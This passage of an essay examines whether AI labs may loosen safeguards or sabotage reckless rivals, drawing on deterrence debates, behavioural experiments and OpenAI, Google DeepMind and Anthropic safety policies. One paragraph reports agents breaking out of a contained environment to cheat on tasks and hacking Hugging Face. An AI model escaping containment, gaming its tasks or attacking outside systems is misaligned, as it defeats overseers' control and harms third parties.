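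IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* presents the argument as a forecast of what great powers will do, which leaves open whether they would be right to do it. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) give a moral defence in reply to Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, who had called the threat of sabotage unilateral and coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the bid for total dominance is unilateral and coercive, and that threatening to disrupt it is self-defence.

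That is a reasonable reply when a state is seeking dominance, because its intentions are part of the threat, as Luban requires. It does less to justify sabotaging a developer that is merely careless. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that loss of control would endanger even a state's allies, but this raises the problem of the polluter again.

Their suggested red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with full autonomy. David Abecassis objects that this might take only days or weeks, too little time for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give months to years. If so, rivals would have time to act but also to negotiate, and the danger would be less imminent. Hendrycks and Khoja call their scheme pre-emption and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear development, but by Shue's definition both look more like prevention.

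Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that any clear threshold exists, because he expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and at different speeds in different fields. He also thinks MAIM's threat to attack is not credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit enough of the other's AI industry without using nuclear weapons. With unclear thresholds and poor intelligence, each side would watch the other with near paranoia, and a misreading could start a war. Cold War deterrence depended on each side's ability to retaliate after an attack, whereas MAIM depends on a standing threat to attack first.

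AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) also argues that states would find it harder to observe each other's progress than the proposal assumes. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility is dangerous, but blame the race itself. They think that states will be tempted to attack in any case, and that agreed warnings, inspections and graduated responses are better than none.

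Comparing deterrence only with an unregulated race is too easy. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while each improves its intelligence, keeps up in AI and makes its society harder to damage. A rule consequentialist would have to ask whether this arrangement or deterrence by threat of attack would do more good if states generally accepted it, and neither has a track record. *Against racing to AGI* notes that the risk of escalation rises both under deterrence and in a race. It adds that deterrence would probably be temporary, because better hardware and algorithms would keep making dangerous systems easier to build. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) allows that the threat alone might lead states to police themselves, but says they might also carry it out in increasingly serious ways.

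### Weak evidence and irreversible harm

The ethics of preventive war is in some ways too strict a model for AI. Sabotage can do much less harm than an invasion, so on Hooker's sliding scale a smaller disaster could justify it. Waiting may also be more dangerous with AI, because a state can often survive a first strike and fight back, but nobody could respond after human extinction.

How much this matters depends on the quality of the lab's evidence. Suppose a lab worries about a rival in 1,000 cases, and in 50 of them the rival really is about to cause a catastrophe. The lab recognises 45 of the 50, but it also raises the alarm in 190 of the 950 harmless cases, or one in five. Only 45 of its 235 alarms, or 19%, are then correct.

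That 19% is far below the 55% that labs needed in the earlier comparison of readings, where a correct response gained 100 and a false alarm lost 100. But if the harm is irreversible and preventing it is worth 1,000, the permissive reading does better even at 19%, with an average gain of about 111 before subtracting the harm from teaching it.

So weak evidence alone doesn't defeat the case for pre-emption when the stakes are high enough. The verdict also depends on how much harm a false alarm does and how much the permission itself adds. If a false alarm does 300 units of harm, perhaps because the rival's government retaliates, the average gain of 111 becomes a loss of about 51. And if labs that know about the permission start hiding from and sabotaging one another, the extra harm per occasion could easily exceed 111. Luban's and Shue's arguments are mainly about this extra harm. Nobody has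 measured it for AI companies, but it is unlikely to be small, because the permission makes careful labs targets too.

The calculation also assumes that sabotage works and that the lab has no lawful way to get the same result. If sabotage only delays the rival, the rival may become more secretive and rush more.

### Why a state's permission would not pass to a company

Even states have only a doubtful right to use preventive force on their own, which is the right a lab would want to claim. Another article from the Carnegie Council argues that preventive war can be morally justifiable, but that the United Nations Charter leaves preventive force to the Security Council. The right would revert to individual states only if the Council were wholly ineffective. Banta (2018) discusses proposals by Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane, and separately by Michael Doyle, that would also place preventive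 war within stronger international institutions.

The reasoning behind these proposals counts more heavily against a company than against a state. A state can claim that no working authority stands above it, but a lab and its domestic rival are both subject to courts, regulators and police, who can demand documents that the lab would otherwise have to steal. If the rival is abroad, the lab can take its evidence to its own government. If it acts alone instead, the foreign state may blame that government, and people who never agreed to the sabotage could suffer the retaliation.

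A company also can't make good use of deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to discuss their red lines and signal how they would respond if a rival crossed them, so that sabotage is seldom necessary. A company that publicly threatened to wreck a competitor's project would invite prosecution, so it would have to act in secret, and a threat can't deter a rival that doesn't know about it. The company would do all the damage of the breach without the main benefit that Hendrycks and Khoja claim for the policy.

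Companies also have an unusually direct interest in the outcome, since one that disables a competitor can take its customers. Governments have selfish motives too, as the Iraq war suggests, but a code that gave companies permission to stop a rival first would let many more parties make that decision, and each would stand to profit from deciding to act.

Private action is not always wrong. The person who breaks into the failing dam's control room needs no public office if nobody can reach the authorities. Jenkins's soldier, who has lost contact with superiors, is in much the same position. A lab might be too, if it had tested a rival's system itself, found it catastrophic, and had only hours before release with no official able to intervene. But a lab whose government has examined the evidence and declined to act is in a different position, because it has reached the people with authority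 to decide and failed to persuade them.

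## What experiments show about people who are given an excuse to break a rule

Hooker's case for simple rules depends partly on a prediction that people tend to think an exception covers them when they would benefit from it. This implies that AI labs would too often invoke an exception based on a rival's conduct, and that labs in danger of losing would invoke it most. Nobody has tested this on AI developers, but economists and psychologists have tested parts of it on tens of thousands of other people.

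### A race for a £2 prize

The closest experiment is a game for human players based on the kind of race that Han and colleagues simulated. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338 of them, from 172 pairs. Each player ran a company competing with one other. In every round, both players chose either Safe, which moved their company forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved it 1.5 steps, and then saw each other's choice. The game lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth onwards each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

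Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. Unsafe also paid better in each round:

| Player's choice | Points if the rival chooses Safe | Points if the rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

A player who had chosen Unsafe and won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment. A winner in the 60% treatment who had chosen Unsafe in a third of the rounds faced a 20% risk.

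In the two riskier treatments, two players who always chose Safe could expect 59 points each, while two who always chose Unsafe could expect about 27 each if the maximum risk was 60% and about 7 if it was 90%. Yet players in both treatments chose Unsafe about 56% of the time, compared with 64% when the maximum risk was 10%.

Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The 60% and 90% treatments differed by only 0.03 standard deviations. The 10% treatment, which the researchers added later, differed from both by about a third of a standard deviation.

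The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that the best predictor of an Unsafe choice was the rival's previous move. In one analysis, a rival's Unsafe move multiplied the odds of an Unsafe reply by about 2.4, which would raise a 50% chance to 70%. The size of this effect is uncertain. For players who had just chosen Safe, the main analysis gives an odds ratio of 1.9, while the analysis planned in advance, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, gives 1.3 and narrowly misses statistical significance (p = 0.057).

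The evidence that falling behind leads players to choose Unsafe is weaker, despite the paper's title. When both players had just chosen Safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. That result is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it is no longer significant if the analysis leaves out the player's first-round choice. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, those further ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

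The experiment gives reasonable evidence that people respond to recklessness with recklessness, but only a hint that those who are losing do so most. Choosing Unsafe resembles cutting safety steps, but these players had no disaster to prevent. A setback hurt only the player who suffered it, and no rule required anyone to choose Safe. So the experiment measures the temptation to copy a rival, but doesn't show how people would use a clause meant to protect others. It does suggest that a clause triggered by a rival's recklessness alone would apply just when that temptation was strongest.

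### When other people break the rule

Many people are conditional cooperators, who do their part as long as enough others do theirs. Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025), in *Why people follow rules*, found something similar even for a pointless rule. Most of their 14,034 participants had to move a circle across a screen past a red traffic light while their payment shrank. The rule was to wait for green. Waiting cost about half the money, and jumping the light hurt nobody, but between 55% and 70% of people waited.

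Gächter and colleagues asked people whether they would follow a rule to wait, depending on how many others followed it. The share who said they would wait rose from 28.5% if hardly anyone else did to 56% if nearly everyone did. About a fifth would wait whatever others did, a third would never wait, and 31% would wait only if enough others did. The rest gave less consistent answers.

In a further experiment, people watched recordings of others doing the task. About 77% waited when they saw nobody else. Adding one rule-breaker to a group lowered compliance by about 8 percentage points, and when all six people went through the red light, 55% still waited. Seeing others obey had no significant effect. In *Group Identity and Peer Effects in Rule‐Following*, Bicchieri, Gächter and colleagues (2025) also found that examples of rule-breaking lead to more of it.

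So a reckless rival would probably weaken some labs' compliance even if the code gave them no excuse. Gächter and colleagues found that people who saw others break a rule considered breaking it less inappropriate, though they considered obeying it as appropriate as before. A permissive reading of the prevent-disaster clause would reinforce that tendency. But most people kept waiting at the light even beside six rule-breakers, so a strict code might not collapse as soon as one developer ignored it. That rule was arbitrary, and people may be more attached to rules that protect someone. Compliance rose from 55% to 61% when jumping the light also cancelled a $1 donation to the Red Cross.

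### Losing a contest

Competition by itself seems to have little effect on how morally people behave. For *Competition and moral behavior*, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) had 45 research teams each design an experiment to test this, and randomly assigned 18,123 people to the experiments. The teams registered their designs in advance, so nobody could leave out disappointing results. On average, competition made behaviour worse by 0.085 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.022 to 0.147). At that effect size, a randomly chosen person who had competed would behave less morally than a randomly chosen person who hadn't about 52% of the time.

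Huber and colleagues estimate that the true effect of competition varies between experimental designs with a standard deviation of 0.185, about twice the size of the average effect, so competition probably improves behaviour in some settings. They also found no clear effect in the half of the designs that other teams had rated more highly.

One of the 45 teams looked at winners and losers separately. Pairs of people competed at guessing numbers and then played a game that tested their honesty. Losers became more dishonest by 0.34 standard deviations, while winners didn't change, a member of the team reports in *Does competition make us less moral?* (Medical Xpress, 2023). This would fit the prediction that labs in danger of losing are the most likely to abuse an exception. But the team found the pattern only by exploring its data afterwards, and nobody had yet replicated it. Together with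 the barely significant result from the AI race, it makes the prediction plausible but doesn't establish it.

### Excuses for lying and for harmful trades

Psychologists often study lying with a die. A participant rolls it in private and earns more for reporting a higher number. The experimenters can't tell whether a particular person lied, but they can compare the group's reports with what honest rolls would produce. In *Justified ethicality*, some participants could roll three times, supposedly to check that the die was fair, though only the first roll counted. As a group, their reports looked like the highest of three rolls. Participants lied less when they could see only one roll.

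The extra rolls gave participants more chances to see a high number, while the rule and the pay stayed the same. The chance of a six is 17% on one roll and 42% on at least one of three, so many people could report a six they had actually rolled, even if it wasn't on the roll that counted. Similarly, a lab looking for signs of a rival's recklessness over several years will probably see at least one skipped test or alarming resignation, whether or not the rival is unusually dangerous.

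But most people don't lie as much as they could. Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019) combined 90 studies of this kind, with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries, and found that people give up about three-quarters of what they could gain by lying.

There is some dispute about how far to trust such averages. *The Truth About Lies*, by Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig, pooled 565 experiments on dishonesty. The blog Data Colada objected that even studies in which people flip a coin and report the result are too different to combine. That objection applies less to comparisons within one experiment, such as the one between people who saw three rolls and people who saw one.

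The excuse that someone else would do it anyway is closer to the careful lab's. In *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman (2024) set up markets in which each trade earned the traders money but cancelled a donation for measles vaccines. In one market, each person could trade only one unit, so refusing to trade could prevent some of the harm. In another, any trader could supply the whole market, so others could replace anyone who refused. In the first market, 16% of people attempted trades that brought tiny gains and did comparatively large harm, compared with 83% in the second. When each person could trade three units but still couldn't replace everyone else, the figure was 32%.

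A few unscrupulous traders could have produced that result by doing most of the trading. To rule this out, Ziegler and colleagues ran the open market with people whose earlier choices had shown similar, moderate levels of moral concern, and the result was just as bad. In another version, traders who learned that many others had been active became more active.

Participants rated trading as about equally inappropriate in all the markets, but they followed that standard less when someone else could replace them. Unlike the careful lab, they couldn't claim that taking part would make the outcome less harmful, yet most of them traded.

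*The limits to moral erosion in markets* (Bartling and Özdemir, 2023) tested the same excuse and concluded that a clear social norm can limit its effect. The 2017 version reported more firmly that people didn't use the excuse when the selfish act was immoral under a social norm, but were more inclined to use it when there was no such norm. This is hard to reconcile with Ziegler and colleagues' results, because 841 of their 1,022 participants thought it inappropriate to take €1 instead of letting €1.50 go to the vaccines. A norm evidently isn't always enough to stop people using the excuse. But if clear norms do help, teaching labs a code with exceptions for reckless rivals would give up some of that protection.

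Claims about what would otherwise have happened also make easy excuses. Effron et al. (2024) point out in *Motivated counterfactual thinking and moral inconsistency* that people need only imagination to make such claims, and may have more of them available than facts to support a conclusion they want. The careful lab's whole case depends on such a claim. Lie-Panis, Fitouchi and colleagues (2026) propose in *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules* that societies adopt rigid rules to deal with ambiguity about who is failing to cooperate, even though judging case by case could sometimes give better results. Hooker gives a similar reason for keeping exceptions few.

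### Taking first, with accurate beliefs

One set of experiments counts against part of Hooker's prediction. Ging-Jehli, Schneider and Weber (2019), in *On Self-Serving Strategic Beliefs*, designed a game that resembles pre-emption. Ann and Bob each start with 10 chips, worth about $2 each. Ann can take any even number of Bob's chips. Bob can then spend his remaining chips to take Ann's, gaining two for each one he spends. If Ann takes everything, Bob can't retaliate and she keeps 20 chips, but if she takes nothing, she has to rely on Bob not to take hers.

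Of the 80 people in Ann's role, 50 (62.5%) took everything. They expected Bob to take 8.2 chips on average if they left him alone, while the others expected him to take 4.2. There was no clear sign that the takers had talked themselves into distrusting Bob. Across everyone in Ann's role, the average guess was 6.7, compared with 6.3 among observers with nothing to gain, and the people in Bob's role actually took 5.6. These differences were too small to be statistically significant.

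Ging-Jehli and colleagues also re-examined an earlier experiment by Rafael Di Tella and others, in which people could take tokens from a seller who might be corrupt. Those who could take up to eight tokens guessed that 69% of sellers were corrupt, while those who could take only two guessed 49%. People with more to gain were more suspicious, as Hooker would expect. But 75% of the sellers really were corrupt, so the more suspicious group was also more accurate. A new version of the experiment in Switzerland produced the same pattern.

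We therefore shouldn't assume that a lab with something to gain will exaggerate how bad its rival is. Still, the people in these games knew all the rules and earned money for guessing correctly. A lab has to judge safety work that it mostly can't see, and may wait years to find out whether it was right. Accurate beliefs also didn't stop most people from taking everything. Both fear and greed were reasons to do so, and we can't tell from the experiment which one motivated any particular person. An outsider judging a lab that sabotaged its rival would have the same difficulty.

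### Larger stakes and outside checks

Abeler and colleagues found that people remained about as honest when the payoff was 500 times larger, which is some evidence that the small stakes in these experiments don't explain the results. But even 500 times a few pounds is tiny compared with what an AI company stands to gain or lose, and participants had no reason to believe that lying would save lives. Such a belief might make a developer more careful about the facts, but it could also make breaking a promise feel like a duty, an effect no die-roll study tests.

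The participants also differed from developers. They were mostly anonymous people recruited online or at universities, who would never meet the person they harmed. Developers have professional reputations, colleagues who can object and more time to think. Their greater expertise would help them recognise a real danger, but also help them make a bad excuse sound better.

Outside checks can increase compliance if they are likely to catch people. In the Red Cross donation version of the traffic-light task, Gächter and colleagues added a risk that participants who jumped the light would lose all their money. A 10% risk raised compliance only from 61% to 62%, but a 90% risk raised it to 78%. An auditor who seldom discovers a dropped safety test may therefore do little to discourage it. The penalty in the experiment was automatic, though, and an auditor who publishes findings or a board that can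 dismiss the chief executive might have more influence.

Boards and auditors could also refuse permission before a lab acts, a power nobody in these experiments had. In Ging-Jehli and colleagues' game, a neutral reviewer would have agreed with Ann about how much Bob was likely to take, but could still have asked why she needed all ten of his chips. If she took eight, Bob would have only two left to spend, and she would finish with 14 even if he took as much as he could.

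## What AI developers have written and done about less careful rivals

Three leading AI companies have published policies on how a competitor's carelessness may affect their own safety steps. Outsiders can read a written exception beforehand and check whether its conditions hold, which they can't do with an excuse that a company thinks up under pressure. A written exception also changes which moral rule is at stake. If a company promises to run a test unless a rival releases a dangerous model, it breaks no promise by dropping the test after such a release. But it may still break the rule against imposing grave risk on others, and then it would need the prevent-disaster clause to justify dropping the test.

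### A promise to help a careful rival

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. This is almost the reverse of an exception for reckless rivals, since it applies only to careful ones. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years, with the details left to case-by-case agreements. The Charter doesn't specify who decides whether a project qualifies, and it doesn't require OpenAI to publish its reasons.

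Keeping this promise wouldn't break any moral rule, so it doesn't have to pass the four tests for invoking the clause. The promise matters here because joining forces is one of the milder ways a careful lab can respond to a reckless rival. Suppose two careful labs each have a 30% chance of finishing first and a 5% risk of disaster if they do, while a reckless rival has a 40% chance of finishing first and a 20% risk of disaster if it does. The total risk is 11%. If one careful lab joins the other and together they have a 70% chance of finishing first, the total risk falls to 9.5%, provided the rival doesn't speed up in response.

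The Charter does not cover the case where the project about to succeed is reckless. It also commits OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, on the grounds that advocacy alone would be insufficient. That commitment is a reason to keep up with any rival.

It is unclear how much of the Charter's promise still holds. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* once cited it as part of a structure meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, reports that OpenAI will no longer step aside. That goes a little further than the evidence, because *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) leaves the promise out but doesn't withdraw it, and the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026. Altman does expect periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and other AGI projects on serious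 safety problems before going further. This is a weaker commitment, with no trigger and no duty to stop competing. Altman also promises to be open about when, how and why OpenAI's principles change, and dropping a well-known promise without comment would fall short of that.

### Lower safeguards after a rival's release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains an exception that concerns cutting safety steps. The framework covers severe harm, which means death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model has "High" capability if it significantly increases an existing danger, for instance by helping a novice make a known biological weapon, and "Critical" capability if it creates an unprecedented one.

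If another developer builds or releases such a system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm what has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's, and share information showing this.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the chief executive or a designee decides and can act without the group. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's members. A board committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urged OpenAI to end its leadership's power to override the group. The framework is still in use, since OpenAI (2026) described it in May as the foundation of its approach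 to the most serious risks.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) treats a rival's weaker protections as one of several factors in deciding whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable. Google reasons that releasing its own model is less likely to add much danger if another public model is equally capable and easier to misuse. Google may also relax its security against model theft if comparable models have weaker security. The reasoning about release assumes that Google's deployment safeguards are more effective than the other company's, but for security, matching other companies can be enough.

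Google doesn't list rivals' safeguards as a factor when it judges whether to deploy models that could automate AI research or undermine human control. This omission is sensible because if two companies' systems could each escape control, the second adds a separate danger, whereas a would-be poisoner who already has one unguarded model may gain little from another.

Google leaves the decision to "the appropriate governance function". In a review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a GovAI staff member objects that outsiders cannot tell from this who is responsible for what, or who can block a release. Google aims to tell governments if a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety, but it does not commit to announcing when a rival's weakness influenced a decision.

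OpenAI's advisory group also considers the risk that other companies' models already create when it judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. A rival's carelessness can therefore affect an ordinary release decision without OpenAI having to meet the conditions of its formal exception. This is less visible than using the exception, although OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases.

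Both companies' exceptions assume that a safeguard is pointless if anyone can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. Neither is really a prevent-disaster clause, because neither requires the company to prevent anything. They are closer to Parfit's rule against sacrifices that do no good, which doesn't permit anyone to endanger others.

The case for this permission depends on whether lower safeguards really add no danger, and a rule consequentialist has to ask that about all the labs that would use the permission. Suppose a reckless release raises the yearly chance of a mass poisoning to 10%. Five other labs then loosen their safeguards because each thinks its own model adds only half a percentage point, which it might not consider a meaningful increase. Together they raise the chance to 12.5%, a quarter higher than before. OpenAI's condition that it must remain stricter than the rival limits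 the damage, because two labs can't both loosen their safeguards and still be stricter than each other.

### Anthropic's conditional commitments

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, which set out the protections that models would need at each level of capability. Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put those protections in place before reaching the next level. This resembled Saunders's advice to write down in advance what would make you stop. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a less strict third version (Anthropic 2026).

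Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since 8 July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic no longer commits to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and responsible ones would lose the ability to do safety research. This argument has the form of a prevent-disaster clause because, unlike the reasoning at OpenAI and Google, it holds that going ahead could make the world safer than stopping.

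Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could replace all of the company's researchers at a competitive cost or help double the pace of AI progress. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that argument about its own risk. Anthropic must then match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it does.

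Neither of these situations covers a careful lab with a reckless rival. One reckless competitor near the frontier is enough to release Anthropic from both promises, even if ten others are careful. Uncertainty can also release it. If Anthropic thought it 70% likely that nobody else was close, it would probably be well ahead, but it would hardly have clear evidence of that. These promises put the burden of proof on the case for waiting, unlike the four tests, which put it on whoever wants to take the risk. Anthropic admits it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it does not promise to.

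The policy is stricter about disclosure. If Anthropic judges that the industry is imposing a high level of risk, and justifies going ahead partly by comparing itself with its rivals, it must publish a report, with some redactions. The report must cover how Anthropic's models and protections compare with its rivals', how this affected its judgment, what good continuing would do, and what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy must approve the report. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, must also agree.

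Outside reviewers must examine a report if it covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information. They have no veto, and Anthropic may go ahead before they finish, though it hopes to complete future reviews before the board decides.

Critics and defenders disagree about whether Anthropic broke its word. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi describes the revised policy as abandoning earlier commitments, including one not to proceed if that would be dangerous. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a defence written in a personal capacity, argues that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments.

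The defence is right that a promise with an explicit right of withdrawal is weaker than one without. But its author concedes that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was binding itself. To the extent that employees, customers or governments relied on that impression, the company owed them more than its written terms required.

The timing of Anthropic's policy change is harder to defend. Anthropic says that the situation it fears, in which a careful developer pauses while reckless ones continue, has not yet arisen. It therefore acted on a forecast about its competitors, which in the ethics of war is called preventive action. Still, changing a policy openly before a crisis is better than keeping it until the crisis and then breaking it, and the change by itself endangered nobody.

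### How the exceptions score

The table scores the three exceptions by what each policy requires, since a company might do more than that. The table omits the Charter because it doesn't permit breaking any rule.

| Test | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| The harm prevented is large enough | Not required; the change must only add no meaningful risk | Not required; the added risk must only be acceptable | Partly; the policy covers catastrophes, but Anthropic need not show that it prevents one |
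| No lesser breach would do | Not required | Not required | Partly; Anthropic must report its efforts to warn people and seek regulation |
| The breach is likely to work | Not required | Not required | Partly; Anthropic must discuss the benefits of continuing, if there are any |
| The belief is justified | Mostly; OpenAI must confirm the facts and share evidence, but its chief executive decides | Partly; Google looks at public models but makes the judgment internally | Partly; the board and trust must approve, but doubt about rivals favours going ahead |

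Of the three companies, OpenAI has the best standard of evidence, and Anthropic has the best arrangements for stopping an executive who wants to go ahead. None of them has to show that its exception would reduce the total risk, which is the main thing a lab would have to show under the prevent-disaster clause. The exceptions also don't permit pre-emption, such as sabotaging a rival.

### A pause that didn't wait for rivals

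Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* reports that in the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks after a swarm of its agents broke out of a contained environment to cheat on their assigned tasks and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The pause is some evidence against the argument that competition leaves a careful lab no room to slow down.

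OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company couldn't rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, its then-unreleased model. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) records that it restarted a large training run only on 28 August, after new safety requirements were in place, and that it delayed parts of the release for several weeks. By then OpenAI had concluded that Astra was Critical. In tests that tried to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, though OpenAI doesn't say how much of the improvement came from the extra time.

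OpenAI paused without an agreement that anyone else would stop. It justified the release by the strength of its own safeguards, without appealing to its competitors' weaker ones. But the pause was short, and it followed an accident OpenAI had caused. Any company whose software had just hacked another firm would have legal and commercial reasons to stop and check. Giving up months of a lead because the whole industry is moving too fast is a harder choice, and we can learn little about it from OpenAI's two-week pause.

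### Asking everyone to slow down

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories said that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world doesn't yet have the tools to slow down together.

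The statement gives some support to a lab's claim of necessity, since people inside the companies agree that a coordinated slowdown wasn't readily available. But some signatories had the power to start building one. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added that labs should begin designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that no one is willing to stop unilaterally, so everyone must coordinate. If Gao is right, the pressure each lab complains of comes largely from other labs, many of which say they also want a coordinated slowdown.

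The companies' leaders went further on 12 September. Berkowitz (2026) recounts in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Amodei published an essay arguing that companies need to pace the development of their models. Within nine hours, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had endorsed it, though Hassabis added that the details needed work. Krueger had told Canadian legislators that the heads of AI companies generally didn't believe anyone could defuse the race, but four of them now favoured trying, at least in public.

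According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), the easiest international agreement Amodei proposes would ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. Getting rival powers to test models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still. Amodei argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice little strategic advantage and could make development much safer.

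Amodei committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, with offices, badges and company laptops, whatever other companies did. Altman called this a great idea and said OpenAI would do the same.

This is a small example of a commitment that spread because one company went first. Slowing down is hard to negotiate because no company can see whether the others are keeping their side of a bargain. Outside evaluators wouldn't slow anybody down by themselves, but they could help with that problem.

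The September endorsements did not specify a pace. Berkowitz wondered whether the companies would agree on what "slow" and outside oversight meant, and then follow through. But Altman also said, according to ABC News, that OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing AI safety. That makes it harder for OpenAI to claim that it cannot act until the government does.

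After these endorsements, a lab that wanted to race couldn't honestly say that its main American competitors all rejected slowing down. It could say that talks might fail, but it couldn't claim that they had failed until it had taken part in them.

### China and commercial motives

Martin describes Anthropic and OpenAI as being in a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. But in a true prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing even if the other stops, so assurance wouldn't help. Companies that would slow down once they had assurance are in something more like the stag hunt described earlier. Their public statements can't show which game they are in, because a company that planned to race would also want its rivals to believe it would stop.

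Berkowitz reports that David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. Sacks said a refusal would reveal an attempt at regulatory capture, meaning that the companies wanted rules that served their own interests. A pause that set a company back would be better evidence of sincerity than an essay. But a refusal wouldn't prove Sacks right, because a company can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still believe that stopping alone would be useless.

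There are other reasons to doubt the companies' motives. Martin notes that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public at valuations of more than a trillion dollars. AI stocks fell after the September calls. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others, as Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to make the most advanced AI illegal. But Altman said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do, which was a real commercial concession if safety was the reason.

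As an alternative to racing, a slowdown that companies accept to protect their share prices would reduce the danger just as much as one they accept from conscience. It might not last as long, since they would have less reason to keep to it once the public lost interest.

China is a more serious obstacle, because an American agreement wouldn't bind Chinese developers. Amodei accepts this and argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead, since projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would otherwise pull ahead. This argument supports a limited slowdown rather than a race. If American labs were eight months ahead, they could spend up to eight months on safety before a Chinese lab caught up. If they raced to extend their lead instead, they would spend none of that time on safety.

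Berkowitz wrote in September that nobody in China was having a similar change of heart. Amodei's plan nonetheless includes working with authoritarian governments, and he compares a speed limit to the Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but let each country keep its deterrent. Rivals who distrusted each other signed those treaties, so distrust alone doesn't rule out an agreement with China.

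### What the companies would have done otherwise

Nobody can observe what would have happened in 2026 if Anthropic had not revised its original commitment to pause. The company might have paused and lost its influence, as it feared. Its competitors might have slowed down too, or the conditions for a pause might never have been met. Anthropic might also have broken the commitment when keeping it required a large sacrifice, in which case the revision only made its later conduct more honest.

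It is also hard to tell how OpenAI's and Google's exceptions affect their safeguards. Without a written exception, a company might keep its safeguards for longer, or it might quietly lower them without explaining why. Comparing companies with and without exceptions wouldn't settle this, because they also differ in their leaders, money and models. Because the policies are public, each developer can read how the others would respond to its own carelessness. That could deter carelessness in a developer that wants its rivals to stay careful, or encourage it in one that expects them to loosen their safeguards anyway.

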